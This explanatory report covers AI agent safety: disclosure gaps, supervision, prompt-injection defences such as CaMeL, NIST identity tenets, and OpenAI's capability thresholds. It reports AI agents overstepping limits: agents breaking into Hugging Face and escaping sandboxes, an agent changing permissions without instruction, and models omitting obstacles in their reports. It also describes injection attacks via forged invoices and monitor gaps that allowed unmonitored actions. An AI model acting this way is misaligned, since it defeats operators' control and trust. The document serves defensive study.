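For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, from its price to the ways a user can stop it. They relied on public material and did not test the agents. They wrote "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they could confirm that something did not exist. They gave developers four weeks to correct the drafts, but only four developers offered substantive comments.

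### What developers publish

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including guardrails, isolation, test results and known incidents. The researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 entries in the other 37 fields (about 8%). Developers therefore document most aspects of their agents fairly well, but not safety.

The Index grades autonomy by the user's role, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch.

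| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety entries with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications | 12 | Levels 1–3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 | 60% |
| Business platforms | 13 | Often levels 3–5 once deployed | 66% |

Operators have less public evidence of safety for the more autonomous types of agent. Autonomy may not be the cause, because the large AI companies publish the most and each type comes from a different mix of companies.

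Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own system cards, which are developers' reports on a system's abilities and risks: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code's safety tests refers to a section of the card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5.

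They name Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as the three agents with documented outside testing. They found nothing for 23 others, which leaves four unexplained. Some of these four may have published partial information. HubSpot, for example, reports penetration testing of its agent builder, Breeze, but gives no method or results.

### Comparison with the first index

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, did a similar exercise for 67 systems available at the end of 2024.

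| Public information | End of 2024 (67 systems) | End of 2025 (30 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Results of the developer's safety tests | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
| Safety tests by outsiders | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

The percentages rose, but the samples are too different to show a trend. The first index included 18 academic projects, while the second required a prominent product or developer. Casper and colleagues had found that most of the publicly tested systems came from a few large companies. Restricting the sample to prominent developers would therefore raise the percentages even if no developer had changed its practice. Even with this change in sampling, the share of systems with outside tests hardly changed.

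### What silence about testing means

A developer that publishes no results may still have tested its agent. If 60% of developers tested for safety and a quarter of those published the results, 53% of the developers that published nothing would still have run tests. If four-fifths of those that tested had published, the figure would be only 23%. The absence of published results is therefore strong evidence that a developer did no testing only if most developers that test also publish, and nobody knows what share of them do.

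Developers may also share results privately with large customers, or publish them in languages other than English and Mandarin, the two that Staufer and colleagues covered. But a test gives operators no reason to rely on an agent if they can't see it. Published results need scrutiny too, since Casper and colleagues warn that developers could respond to an index with selective or perfunctory disclosures.

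### Reports on models and reports on agents

Much of the published safety testing covers models rather than the agents built on them. A developer tests its model with particular tools and instructions, and another company then builds an agent on it with different tools, memory and permissions. The developer's report might show that the model obeys 1% of hostile emails, but it can't show whether the finished agent can edit the list of approved suppliers or asks before paying. The software around a model can also make it easier or harder to hijack.

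Reports on models are still useful because nearly all 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one good report can inform many operators. But responsibility for everything else is divided. A business that builds an agent with HubSpot's Breeze can't inspect the OpenAI model inside it, and HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use the agent. Only the operator of such an agent can test the finished combination. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

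### How teams keep agents dependable

Few operators seem to run formal tests. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results use the 86 survey responses about agents in live or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agent without a set of test tasks with known answers. In the survey, 74% of respondents relied on people to check the agent's output. Only 31 people answered that question, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could be from about 57% to 86%.

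Teams mostly limit what an agent can do before a person intervenes, rather than proving that the agent is reliable. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps without human intervention. If each step had a 0.1% chance of a serious violation, the chance of at least one in ten steps would be only about 1%.

Sixteen of the 20 teams also used structured workflows instead of letting the agent plan freely. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. Another investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. A third has the same permissions as the person using it, a rule that would stop an intern from getting the payroll file through the email assistant.

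The teams interviewed put correctness ahead of security and expected these restrictions to provide security as well. That expectation is only partly justified, because 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, and an agent that can only read a file can still reveal its contents to the wrong person. About half of the agents served their company's own employees, which reduces exposure to hostile outsiders, but that protection disappears when a company opens the agent to customers.

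Some teams use a second model to score the agent's answers. They send low-scoring answers to experts and also check a random sample of the rest. The random sample is a sensible precaution because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' own confidence doesn't reliably indicate when they are wrong. Teams also found that a newer model could break an agent designed around an older one, and some kept the old model running alongside the new one.

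The study covers only agents that reached at least a pilot, so it can't show how often teams took the same precautions and failed anyway. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own professional networks and caution against treating the percentages as estimates for all deployed agents.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Coding agents often get more freedom. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often. Anthropic's own staff relaxed their supervision as the agent improved. In August they stepped in 5.4 times a session on average, but by December only 3.3 times, and over the same months the agent became twice as likely to succeed at their most difficult work, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026).

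Anthropic concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". The longest turns last over 45 minutes, much less than the time horizons of several hours that METR reports. But a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, and METR's main figure is for tasks that the agent completes only half the time. The overhang is therefore probably smaller than it looks. Also, comparing autonomy with capability can't show that granting more autonomy would be safe.

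The approval rate is a poor measure of supervision. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If 1% of requests were harmful, a careful user could reject all of those and still approve 97% overall, while a user who rejected 3% at random would catch only 3% of the harmful ones. Users also tire of checking, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". This is unsurprising, since Anthropic reports in a later study that people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week.

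Anthropic has now made auto mode, which it presents as a safer way to skip permission requests, the default on several plans. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That may well be true, but the company was testing its own product, and manual review is a weak baseline because people approve nearly everything. The new default also makes future data harder to interpret, because a rise in autonomy could reflect the setting more than users' trust.

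### Why monitoring after deployment is hard

An operator that lacks good tests could watch how its agent behaves in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examine the obstacles to doing this in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six kinds, covering whether a system works as intended, whether its service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society more widely.

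Operators can't tell whether an agent is getting worse without correct answers to compare its work against, and they often don't have those answers or get them late. If an email assistant pays an inflated invoice, for example, nobody may notice until the annual audit.

Changes in the rate of rare failures are hard to detect even when people notice every failure. Suppose the assistant handles 200 tasks a day, and a model update doubles its rate of serious violations from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The expected number of violations rises from 0.6 to 1.2 a month. One violation in a month would be unremarkable at either rate, so the operator could need a year or more of records to detect the change, and may have changed the model again by then.

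The records may also be split among the mail service, the bank, the harness and the model's developer, and privacy law or contracts may prevent them from sharing what they hold. Human reviewers can't keep up with a large system, and comprehensive automated monitoring can be expensive. Models may also behave differently when they detect monitoring.

Workshop participants added that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that it is unclear where to report a model's misbehaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. These comments show which problems experts notice, but not how much harm each causes. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected how people use these systems.

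Many products also lack basic controls. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. Four had no documented way to stop the agent.

### Whether powers follow evidence

People adjust an agent's permissions based on how they have seen it behave, but personal experience is much better evidence of everyday reliability than of security. After 750 sessions without a serious problem, a user can be 95% confident only that such problems occur in fewer than about 1 in 250 sessions, and even that assumes the sessions are independent. Few of those sessions are likely to have involved an attacker. The cautious teams in the study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues allow for this by keeping runs short and permissions narrow.

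Some products give agents much more autonomy than the public evidence of their safety supports. Comet, for example, gives users little opportunity to intervene while it carries out a task, yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing specific to it. Security researchers had already reported several prompt-injection flaws in it during 2025.

These surveys also miss some of the most important agents. The Index leaves out most specialised agents and covers only products open to the public. It would have excluded most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Its data also predate the most capable models of 2026, as do the data on teams and on Claude Code's longest turns.

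## Designs that limit what an agent can do, and what can be proved about them

An operator that can't find out how often attackers will mislead its agent can try to depend less on that rate by putting security controls in the software around the model, so that a misled model still can't cause the forbidden effect. A hostile email might persuade the email assistant to send money to a stranger, but the payment will fail if the payment service rejects every account that isn't on the finance director's list.

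Training a model to resist hostile text, or filtering what it reads, only lowers the attack success rate, and a persistent attacker can eventually succeed even when the rate is low. The Frontier Model Forum calls such filters probabilistic controls. It also recommends deterministic controls, which sit outside the model and can't be overridden by text in its context. For example, a block on network connections works the same way however cleverly an attacker words an email. This consistency makes it possible to prove things about such controls, but only about effects that somebody has named in advance.

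### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between a model that plans and a model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how the parts fit together:

1. A planning model receives the manager's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no emails.
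2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the values that the program asked for.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and keeps track of the labels as the program uses the values.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a function that checks the call and its labels and then allows or blocks it.

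Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices. In simplified form, the planning model might write:

```
for message in search_inbox("invoice", since="Monday"):
    d = read(message, "supplier, amount, account number")
    pay(d.account, d.amount)
```

One of the messages is a forged invoice that gives a fraudster's account number under a real supplier's name and contains a hidden instruction to forward the payroll file. The quarantined model may well try to follow the instruction, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step that forwards a file. The worst the model can do is return false values. In this case it accurately returns the account number on the invoice, which is the fraudster's.

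The program then reaches the payment. The account number's label shows that the number came from an outside email, but the company's policy requires account numbers to come from the approved list or the manager. The interpreter therefore blocks the payment, and the harness can refer the decision to the manager.

This policy would also block all genuine invoices, because their account numbers arrive by email too. A better program takes only the supplier's name and the amount from the invoice, and looks up the account number on the approved list. The number then comes from a trusted source, although an outsider's email still determines which entry the program looks up. If the policy allows this, a forger can trick the company into paying an approved supplier for nothing, but can't send the money to an account that isn't on the list.

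### What CaMeL guarantees

In an ordinary agent, the model chooses each action after reading both the manager's request and any text written by outsiders. In CaMeL, the planning model reads only the request, so outsiders' text can't change the program it writes, and the interpreter makes only the calls that the policy allows. If the policy forbids payments to unlisted accounts, no such payment happens, however many emails an attacker sends. An attack success rate can't provide this assurance, because it covers only the attacks that testers tried.

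The guarantee holds only under these assumptions:

- The request is genuine, and the manager hasn't pasted hostile text into it.
- The tool descriptions are honest. The planning model needs them to write the program, so a poisoned description could change the plan.
- The labels are correct. A shared file that outsiders can edit must not count as internal.
- The policies forbid what the operator wants to prevent.
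- The interpreter and the tools contain no flaws that let an action bypass the policy.

A fixed program can still let outsiders' text determine an agent's actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL, including a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model never saw the file's contents, but it wrote a program with a branch for each tool and let those contents determine which branch to run. With the policies switched off, this led to two successful attacks that the researchers had not expected. Writing such a program took some skill, so a better planning model could make this problem more common.

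A stronger property, which security researchers call noninterference, requires an agent's actions A to stay the same whatever outsiders write. For any user request q, this means A(q, u) = A(q, u′) for all outside texts u and u′. No email could hijack such an agent, but it couldn't pay invoices either, because the amount has to depend on what the supplier wrote. A useful agent therefore needs exceptions, and the policies determine which ones it gets.

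### What the protection costs

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and plants prompt injections in the data they read. According to the current version of the CaMeL paper, the design solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. At these rates, an assistant with 200 tasks a day would leave about 14 more of them for people to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the reduction comparatively modest, and notes that CaMeL was far more secure than simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or limiting the available tools.

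*The LLMbda Calculus* reports much less favourable results for CaMeL. With policies off, injections in one category succeeded in 138 of 141 trials on the model MiMo-v2.5, so separating the two models gave almost no protection against them. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The difference from the original result could come from the models, the policies or the scoring. For example, if a policy makes the agent ask the user a question and the benchmark has no user to answer, the task counts as a failure, whereas in a real office the manager could answer in a minute.

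The trade-off may not be permanent. In the same tests, another design, RANDORI, had near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. Operators should still want to see this result on tasks like their own, because AgentDojo's tasks and attacks are public and designers can tailor their defenses to them.

Few attacks remain. In one that succeeded against CaMeL, the user asked the agent to make a payment as a document directed, but an attacker had altered the document. CaMeL's designers place this case outside the threats it is meant to stop. In the other case, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring program mistook the quotation for a successful attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independent designs, including CaMeL and RANDORI, ran into the same few cases, and concludes that these cases mark a limit of the whole approach.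 This is plausible, because the label on an account number shows where the number came from, not whether it is correct.

### Other ways to limit an agent

CaMeL is an example of information-flow control, which restricts what a program can do with data according to where the data came from. A simpler design checks each tool call without tracking sources. The harness might allow payments only to listed accounts and below £500, and emails only to known customers. Operators can add such checks to an existing agent, which can still change its plan as it goes. But if the assistant copies salaries into an email to a known customer, the email passes the check, because only a label would show that the text came from the payroll file.

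A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. It suits agents that write their own code, because its limits apply whatever the code does. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, recommends sandboxes for agents that run on a person's own computer, where they might otherwise have all of that person's access. The access a sandbox does allow also needs care. An agent that can load web pages can leak private data by putting it in the address it requests, so some developers stop their agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already publicly indexed.

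Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, an agent should have no more than two of the following in any one session: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with outsiders. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar rule aimed at preventing data theft, and suggests ways for an email agent to comply, such as reading only messages from trusted senders or writing only to approved recipients.

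The email assistant's job needs all three powers. The company could split the work between an agent that reads strangers' emails and another that makes payments, but if the reading agent passes on a free-text summary, that summary can contain hostile text. Passing only fixed kinds of value, such as an amount and a supplier's name, removes most of the risk and is close to CaMeL's design. The rule also offers little protection against mistakes. An assistant that reads only colleagues' messages complies with the rule but can still delete 5,000 emails to free up space.

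| Design | What it restricts | Effect on an invoice with a fraudster's account number | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-flow control | Use of data from the wrong source | Blocks payment if the account number must come from a trusted source | The agent must plan ahead; somebody must write policies |
| Check at each tool call | Calls with forbidden details | Blocks payment if the account isn't on the list | Somebody must write rules for each tool |
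| Sandbox | Files, programs and connections | None, if the agent is allowed to use the payment service | The agent loses useful resources |
| Rule of Two | Combinations of powers | Requires supervision, because the task needs all three powers | People's time, or separate agents |

An operator can combine these designs, but their guarantees don't automatically extend to groups of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows how an injection can spread from one agent to another. If the accountant's agent reads a hostile document and sends the email assistant a request based on it, the assistant's planning model reads that request directly. The assistant then treats an outsider's text as if the manager had written it.

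### NIST's tenets for agent identity

Every design that checks permissions needs to know which agent is acting and for whom. Many operators make this impossible by letting agents log in as people. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, warns that nobody can then tell from the logs whether the agent or the person took an action. Its members report that private equity firms have given AI assistants their partners' credentials for work on mergers, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. These anecdotes don't show how common the practice is, though NIST also describes it as common.

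Booth (2026) and three co-authors, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles for NIST on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what they require, which falls into five functions:

- Identity: each agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it.
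- Access: permissions are minimal, temporary and revocable.
- Oversight: people become involved when the stakes rise.
- Separation: the rules on what an agent may do are separate from the model's decisions about what to try.
- Records: the agent's actions go into a log that it can't alter and that reveals tampering.

The tenets draw on more than 600 responses to a paper that NIST's cybersecurity centre published in February, so they reflect wide professional experience. But nobody has yet measured how much harm they prevent, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them.

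Many agents carry long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them. Operators can already replace these with credentials that expire within minutes, cover one service and work only for the agent that requested them. They can also have a separate program, called a proxy, add the credential to each request so that the agent never sees it. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that neither measure stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. A proxy that adds credentials to any request the agent makes is itself a confused deputy, a program that others can trick into misusing its powers.

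### How the tenets stop a confused deputy

Thakker suggests that an agent doing a task for one user should carry that user's identity as well as its own, and be able to do only what both are allowed to do. The safest rule is to allow only those actions that the task also needs, A ∩ U ∩ T, where A is the set of actions allowed to the agent, U the set allowed to the user and T the set the task needs.

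Under this rule, the intern who asks the email assistant for the payroll summary gets nothing, because the file is in A but not in U. Delegation makes the agent's powers depend on who is asking.

If the manager asks the assistant to pay invoices and one invoice contains an instruction to forward the payroll summary, delegation alone would not stop the attack. The manager may read the summary, so it is in both A and U. Least privilege stops the attack because paying invoices doesn't require payroll data, so the summary isn't in T.

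Both protections fail if the model decides who is asking and what the task needs, because a persuasive email could lead it to act as if the manager wanted the payroll summary. Separate software must therefore make these decisions by applying fixed rules to the signed-in session and the recorded task. According to Biometric Update's summary of the tenets, stopping a confused deputy takes all of these measures together.

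Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a way to limit the authority of an assistant that files requests for access to company data. During early testing, a user mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had told it to. In the improved design, the user confirms one specific request, and the system records the agent, the user, the dashboard and the single permitted action. The receiving system accepts that record only once, and the authority expires if the agent doesn't use it.

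If the request goes through but the reply times out, an identical second attempt returns the original tracking number instead of creating a new request. The same mechanism would stop an email assistant from paying an invoice twice after a lost confirmation, a failure that the Princeton reliability tests could not detect. Single-use authority therefore protects against unreliable agents as well as hostile outsiders.

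Least privilege is harder to apply to open-ended work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), asks how to set minimal permissions when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Granting permissions during the task and withdrawing them afterwards would help, but a person or a system must decide whether each new request is justified. The Frontier Model Forum adds that temporary permissions are poorly suited to recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

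### Harm within the rules

Even with perfect enforcement, an agent can do damage through actions its permissions allow. The assistant could pay a listed supplier for goods that never arrived, or pay genuine invoices from the account that holds next week's wages. A policy could forbid each of these once somebody has thought of it. Thakker's more general advice, for agents that change a company's computer systems, is to let the agent propose a change but require a separate permission to apply it, along with the same review that a person's change would get. An assistant could similarly prepare payments for someone else to release, although the company would save less time.

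Labels offer some defence against false data that contains no instructions. If the assistant's false note that the company pays for printing on dispatch keeps its "outside email" label, a policy can block any payment based on it until somebody checks the contract.

This works less well as the assistant summarises and merges its notes, because a merged note is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. If each note combines ten items and a fifth of all items come from outsiders, only about 11% of notes (0.8^10) will contain no outside material. The operator must then block most of what the assistant has learned, relax the policy or pay people to check notes.

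A proof that an agent obeys its policies also doesn't show that the policies are right. An assistant that can edit the list of approved accounts could add a missing supplier and then make a payment that passes every check. The fault lies in the sequence of calls, each of which looks acceptable alone. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that software can check a whole plan before it runs. Someone still has to think of the rules, which could forbid payments to any account the agent added, or require something to happen eventually, such as a notice to each supplier.

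### Approvals

Many designs hand difficult cases to a person, who may tire of checking them. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which criminals send a victim so many requests to confirm a login that the victim eventually approves one.

Good policies reduce the number of questions the assistant has to ask. If it handles 50 invoices a week and must ask about every account number that arrives by email, the manager will get 50 requests and probably stop reading them. If it looks up account numbers on the approved list and asks only when a supplier is missing, the manager may get only one or two. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. CaMeL's programs would suit this well, because the planning model writes them before any hostile text can influence them.

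The approval must also come from a person. If the agent can press its own "approve" button, the record doesn't show that a person agreed, so for risky actions the harness should require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a physical key. A separate risk is that an agent that can ask its user for information may ask for a password, which could let it act as that user.

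US officials disagree about how many of an agent's actions people can approve. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that at an October event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued that a person must always be involved. An Agriculture Department security lead doubted that his agency had the staff for this at every step, and preferred narrow privileges and continuous monitoring. The second position seems more realistic for routine actions, as long as people still approve the few actions that can't be reversed.

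### Flaws in the containing software

The designs so far assume that the interpreter, the sandbox and the permission server work as intended. Such software has long had bugs, but agents can now find them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had first reached the internet through a service that was meant to help isolate them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US agencies now advise organisations that train or test agents to expect that the agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

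An agent with a terminal can probe the software around it by trying a command, reading the error message and trying something else, for days if its budget allows. CaMeL's planning model has few such opportunities because it writes a program in a restricted language before it has seen any data. This restriction also makes CaMeL unsuitable for much of the work that operators most want from capable agents, such as finding a bug, where each step depends on the result of the last.

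CaMeL also protects mainly against outsiders. Keeping hostile text away from the planning model doesn't help if the model itself tends to exceed its instructions. In that case, only the policies and the sandbox can block its actions, and they work the same way whether an attacker or the model itself caused the action.

### Whether the link between capability and risk loosens

If an operator can precisely define an effect to forbid, such as a payment to an unlisted account, and the check for it is sound, these designs reduce the chance of that violation to zero, whether the model is weak or strong. The chance therefore doesn't have to fall eightfold when tasks become eight times as long. Greater capability may even reduce the number of tasks lost to the protection, since *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that designs like CaMeL will complete more tasks as models get better at planning and writing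 code.

For everything else, much of the risk moves to another component or to people. Thakker argues that a credential proxy concentrates an agent's authority without removing it, and the same is true of an interpreter or a permission server. A company with 30 agents behind one proxy has one component to secure, which is easier than securing 30, but a flaw in it exposes all 30 agents at once. Risk also moves to the people who write the policies and answer the remaining questions, and they don't become eight times better at this in a year.

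Operators can also cancel the benefit by trusting the agent with more. Suppose an approved list cuts the losses a company expects from its assistant by 95%. If the company then feels safe enough to let the assistant make payments twenty times as large, its expected losses return to their original level.

The opposite mistake is to leave an agent's level of authorisation the same while its capabilities grow. The Kantara Initiative, an organisation that works on digital identity, calls this "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The editable supplier list may have been harmless while the assistant ran on a model that never tried to edit it. If an agent's permissions expired whenever its operator changed the model, somebody would have to review that list again before the stronger model could use it.

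## How developers tie safeguards to capability thresholds

Some developers commit to applying stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-protected computers. These levels are called capability thresholds. The developer tests each new model against them. If a model reaches a threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer must delay release or further training until the safeguards are ready.

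Tying safeguards to capability thresholds is the most explicit rule now in use for matching security to capability. But it requires stronger safeguards only at each threshold, so it doesn't specify how much they should improve with each doubling of the time horizon.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (helping to build better AI).

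| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model could do | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Open unprecedented new routes to severe harm |
| When safeguards must be ready | Before deployment | Before deployment, and during development |
| First model at this level in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

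### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI had some warning that its models were approaching its High threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. This was sensible because it is much easier for a test to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one.

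The next step came with less notice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws published more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it built complete attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

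A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued about what counts as "hardened" under the definition. In later tests by Irregular, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which delayed its product.

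### What the Critical rating required

OpenAI had to guard against criminals who use Astra and against harmful actions that Astra takes on its own. To guard against criminals, it trained Astra to refuse more often. In a test of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its rules) that sought hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. A persistent attacker could still get through at that rate, so OpenAI also uses filters, looks for misuse across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

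OpenAI also restricted access. It planned to give Astra's advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers first, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Separate classifiers check Astra's own reasoning and actions for harmful behavior and can stop a task. A ChatGPT user may be asked to review the action, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A false alarm could stop an email assistant halfway through paying a batch of invoices, so its operator would need a way to tell which ones it had paid.

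Because the Critical threshold also covers development, OpenAI tightened its internal rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring designed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, responders had let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

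### The pauses, and how they ended

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the slowdown may be the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically over hacking concerns.

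A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

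Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Both pauses are over, but the evidence that ending them was safe comes mainly from OpenAI.

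### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI had already released one model rated Critical by then, so a Critical rating alone would not have blocked another. Its reasons for holding the model back concerned trustworthiness, which no capability threshold measures.

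OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. According to Infobae, both are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to report on their work without mentioning obstacles they met. An email assistant with this fault might report that it had dealt with every invoice without mentioning that one payment had bounced.

This resembles one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, or OpenAI may have decided that the fault was tolerable. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause. It has not stated a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it applied the same standard to both models.

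### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause if it lacked the safeguards a model's capabilities called for, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, it dropped this pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over them. It argues that a careful developer who stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and on risk reports, such as the one on Claude Mythos Preview.

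Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close, because that is when a developer is most tempted to continue. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop briefly without waiting for others, but they are weak evidence about longer stops. If time horizons double every four months, the time horizon of a competitor that keeps going grows about 6% during an 11-day pause and eightfold during a year-long one. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for long pauses than for short ones, and an unconditional pledge to pause covers both.

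Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and includes tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments. It also addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down, which is closer to the problem of uninstructed actions than a threshold for hacking skill alone.

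### Late detection

Even when a rule applies during development, some of the training that makes a model Critical happens before anyone knows the stricter rules apply, because developers can only test a model that already exists. OpenAI had already tightened its controls after the July breach, but it did not require monitoring for every use of Astra with tools until it concluded in early August that the model might be Critical.

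An early alarm could narrow this gap. If a capability doubles every four months and the developer tests for it every two, a model could be about 40% past the threshold by the time a test detects it. Setting the alarm at roughly 70% of the threshold would make up for the delay, though few dangerous capabilities can be measured that neatly.

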